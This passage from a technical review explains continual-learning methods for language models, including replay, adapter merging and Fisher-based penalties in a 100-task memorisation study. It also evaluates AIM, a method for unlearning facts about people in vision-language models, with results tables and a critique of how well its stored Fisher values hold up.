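### A hundred tasks and adapters that start afresh

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a much longer sequence in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 small question-and-answer sets, one after another, and then tested it on all of them. One version used random strings of symbols, another used invented facts, and the third used real questions that the model had failed to answer. After plain LoRA training, the model recalled an average of 1.2% of the answers.

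Zhang and colleagues tested 90 combinations of methods, dropping the weaker ones after 10, 20 and 50 tasks. The candidates included online EWC, the version with one running penalty, and Synaptic Intelligence, which uses the same kind of penalty but estimates each weight's importance from how much it helped reduce the loss during training. No method on its own, including online EWC, reached the 50-task stage. The configurations that reached 100 tasks all used replay and merged each finished adapter into the model's weights before starting a new one. The model generated the replayed text, so the researchers stored no old examples.

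The main experiment used Synaptic Intelligence as its weight penalty. Averaged over all combinations of the other methods, it added 0.3 points of final accuracy on the symbols, 5.8 on the invented facts and 6.3 on the real questions. Replay added 9.5, 18.5 and 19.3 points. The most consistent combination, which retained 34.9% on average, used replay, merging, Synaptic Intelligence and a penalty on changes to the model's predictions for the new examples.

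The comparison somewhat favours replay, because the search tried four replay settings but only one strength for each weight penalty. For online EWC, the researchers also set γ to 1, so the running penalty never decayed. Because they rescaled each task's Fisher values to the same average, the penalty was about 99 times as strong by the hundredth task as after the first.

Merging adapters can also make the importance values stored for an adapter's entries inaccurate. Suppose an adapter has two numbers, a and b, and adds ab to a single weight. If the first task ends at a = 2 and b = 3, raising b by 0.1 changes the weight by 0.2, and the stored importance of b reflects this. Merging adds 6 to the weight, and a new adapter starts at a = 0.5 and b = 0. Raising b by 0.1 now changes the weight by only 0.05, so to second order it does a sixteenth of the damage that the stored importance implies.

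The penalty also still centres on b = 3, so it pulls the new adapter towards the old adapter's values even though the merged weight already contains the old update. Zhang and colleagues recognise the mismatch, but their code does not correct for it. In practice, combining Synaptic Intelligence with merging did significantly worse only on the random symbols. Penalising changes to the original weights, as Chen and Garner did, would avoid the problem but require storing importance values for the full matrices.

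After the 100 tasks, the model had lost substantial accuracy on mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks under every method, including those that retained the most answers.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is fine-tuning to remove something from a model, such as private facts about a person. It needs a retain constraint even more than ordinary fine-tuning does, because a model can stop giving the unwanted answers by losing the ability to answer anything.

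Projection can be applied directly to unlearning. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning*, the source of the earlier projection formula for Adam, removes from each unlearning step the component that would change the loss on retained examples to first order. This requires gradients from the retained examples. A developer who receives a deletion request may no longer have those examples, but a Fisher matrix can summarise them in advance.

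Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, use it in this way for models that answer questions about images. The aim is to make a model forget facts about certain people when it sees their faces, without using images of anyone else. The method has two stages:

1. Find one pattern of pixel changes that, when added to any image of the people to forget, makes the unchanged model answer "I don't know" to questions about who they are. The language model never changes, in this stage or the next.
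2. Train the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into features, so that the original images produce the features that the altered images produced in the first stage.

The second stage needs protection for everyone else. For a small weight change Δ, the squared change in an image's features is about ΔᵀFΔ, where F comes from the derivatives of the features. This is the model Fisher for a squared loss, so it requires no labels. Lee and colleagues compute its diagonal over all the people after the original fine-tuning and store it. Because it is a sum over people, they can later subtract the share of those to be forgotten and obtain the retained people's Fisher without their images. With g as the gradient of the unlearning loss, each step is

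Δ = −η(F_all − F_forget)⁻¹g.

With a diagonal matrix, this divides each weight's gradient by that weight's importance to the retained people. It is the soft projection from Natural Continual Learning without the pull back to θ₀, so small steps in harmful directions can accumulate. A diagonal version may also have little effect. In the two-weight example, both Fisher values are 1, so dividing by them leaves the gradient unchanged and training ends at (3, 1), as it would without any constraint.

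The protection is also weaker than the formula suggests. To avoid dividing by numbers near zero, the program adds the average Fisher value to every entry. For the same gradient, a weight of average importance therefore moves half as far as a weight with no importance, and a weight with ten times the average importance moves one eleventh as far. The derivation limits how much the retained features may change per step, but the program uses a fixed learning rate instead of enforcing that limit.

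### How much AIM forgets and keeps

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on ReMem after a request to forget 10% of the people. ReMem is a benchmark designed to ensure that the model has memorised the facts before unlearning. The figures are percentages of answers containing the right keyword. AIM and the first two methods listed below the original model use no retained data.

| Method | People to forget | Same people, new images and wordings | Retained people |
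|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 91.7 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| AIM | 38.3 | 35.1 | 78.8 |
| Gradient difference, with retained data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.6 |
| MANU, with retained data | 20.0 | 25.6 | 98.4 |

Gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten, destroyed the model. So did NPO, a gentler version of the same method. AIM avoided this collapse, but it lost a fifth of the answers about people it was supposed to retain and still gave more than a third of those it was supposed to forget. Two methods that used retained data kept more of the answers to be retained and gave fewer of those to be forgotten. One trains normally on retained examples while raising the loss on the examples to be forgotten, and the other removes selected neurons. But two other methods that used retained data kept only 5%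 and 22% of the retained answers.

On a second benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, AIM preserved nearly everything but caused little forgetting. LLaVA's multiple-choice accuracy on the people it was meant to forget fell from 43.2% to 39.2%, while its accuracy on retained people stayed at about 38.5%. Lee and colleagues describe the forgetting as competitive with methods that use retained data, but that is a generous description of a four-point drop.

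AIM kept general vision intact. When asked about visible details in images of the forgotten people, such as whether someone wore glasses, the model gave an answer with the same meaning as before in 83% of cases. But much of the forgotten information probably remains in the model. A measure of how strongly it still favours the correct answers fell only from 69.1 to 63.9 on ReMem. The language model is also unchanged, so it can still reveal the same facts when a text question names the person.

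### Does a stored Fisher stay valid?

AIM computes its Fisher values once and uses them throughout unlearning, as EWC does in fine-tuning. This is reasonable only if the values stay nearly the same as the weights change. Lee and colleagues checked this by recomputing the values after unlearning and measuring their cosine similarity with the original values, where 1 means the two lists are proportional.

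| Share of people forgotten | Retained people's Fisher, before and after | Forgotten people's Fisher, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.781 | 0.621 |
| 10% | 0.668 | 0.606 |
| 15% | 0.787 | 0.661 |

They call the change in the retained values modest and conclude that the stored copy remains valid, but the change appears larger than that. Even the best rescaling of the old values leaves 55% of the new values' squared length unexplained at a similarity of 0.668, and 38% at 0.787.

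Most of the drop in similarity to between 0.67 and 0.79 probably comes from the movement of the weights rather than from estimation noise. In a separate check, the researchers compared two estimates of the retained Fisher at the same weights, one obtained by subtraction and the other computed directly from different images of the retained people. The similarity was about 0.99.

This directly measures a problem that Schwarz and colleagues raised for EWC in principle. It doesn't show how much harm the drift caused. The loss of retained answers could also come from the diagonal approximation, the mild protection or the lack of any pull back to θ₀. Recomputing the retained Fisher during unlearning would separate these causes, but this is only possible in an experiment, because a real user of AIM would not have the images.

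Lee and colleagues also tested repeated deletion requests. Accuracy on retained people ended at 69.3% when they removed 5% of people and then another 5%, compared with 78.8% when they removed all 10% together.

### Use in released models

No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it used gradient projection or a diagonal Fisher penalty to train a released model. In the published trials, researchers apply the constraints themselves to released models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Developers seldom publish their full training methods, so some may use these tools without saying so. The low to moderate forgetting that Harmon and colleagues found in released models is therefore not evidence that either tool works.
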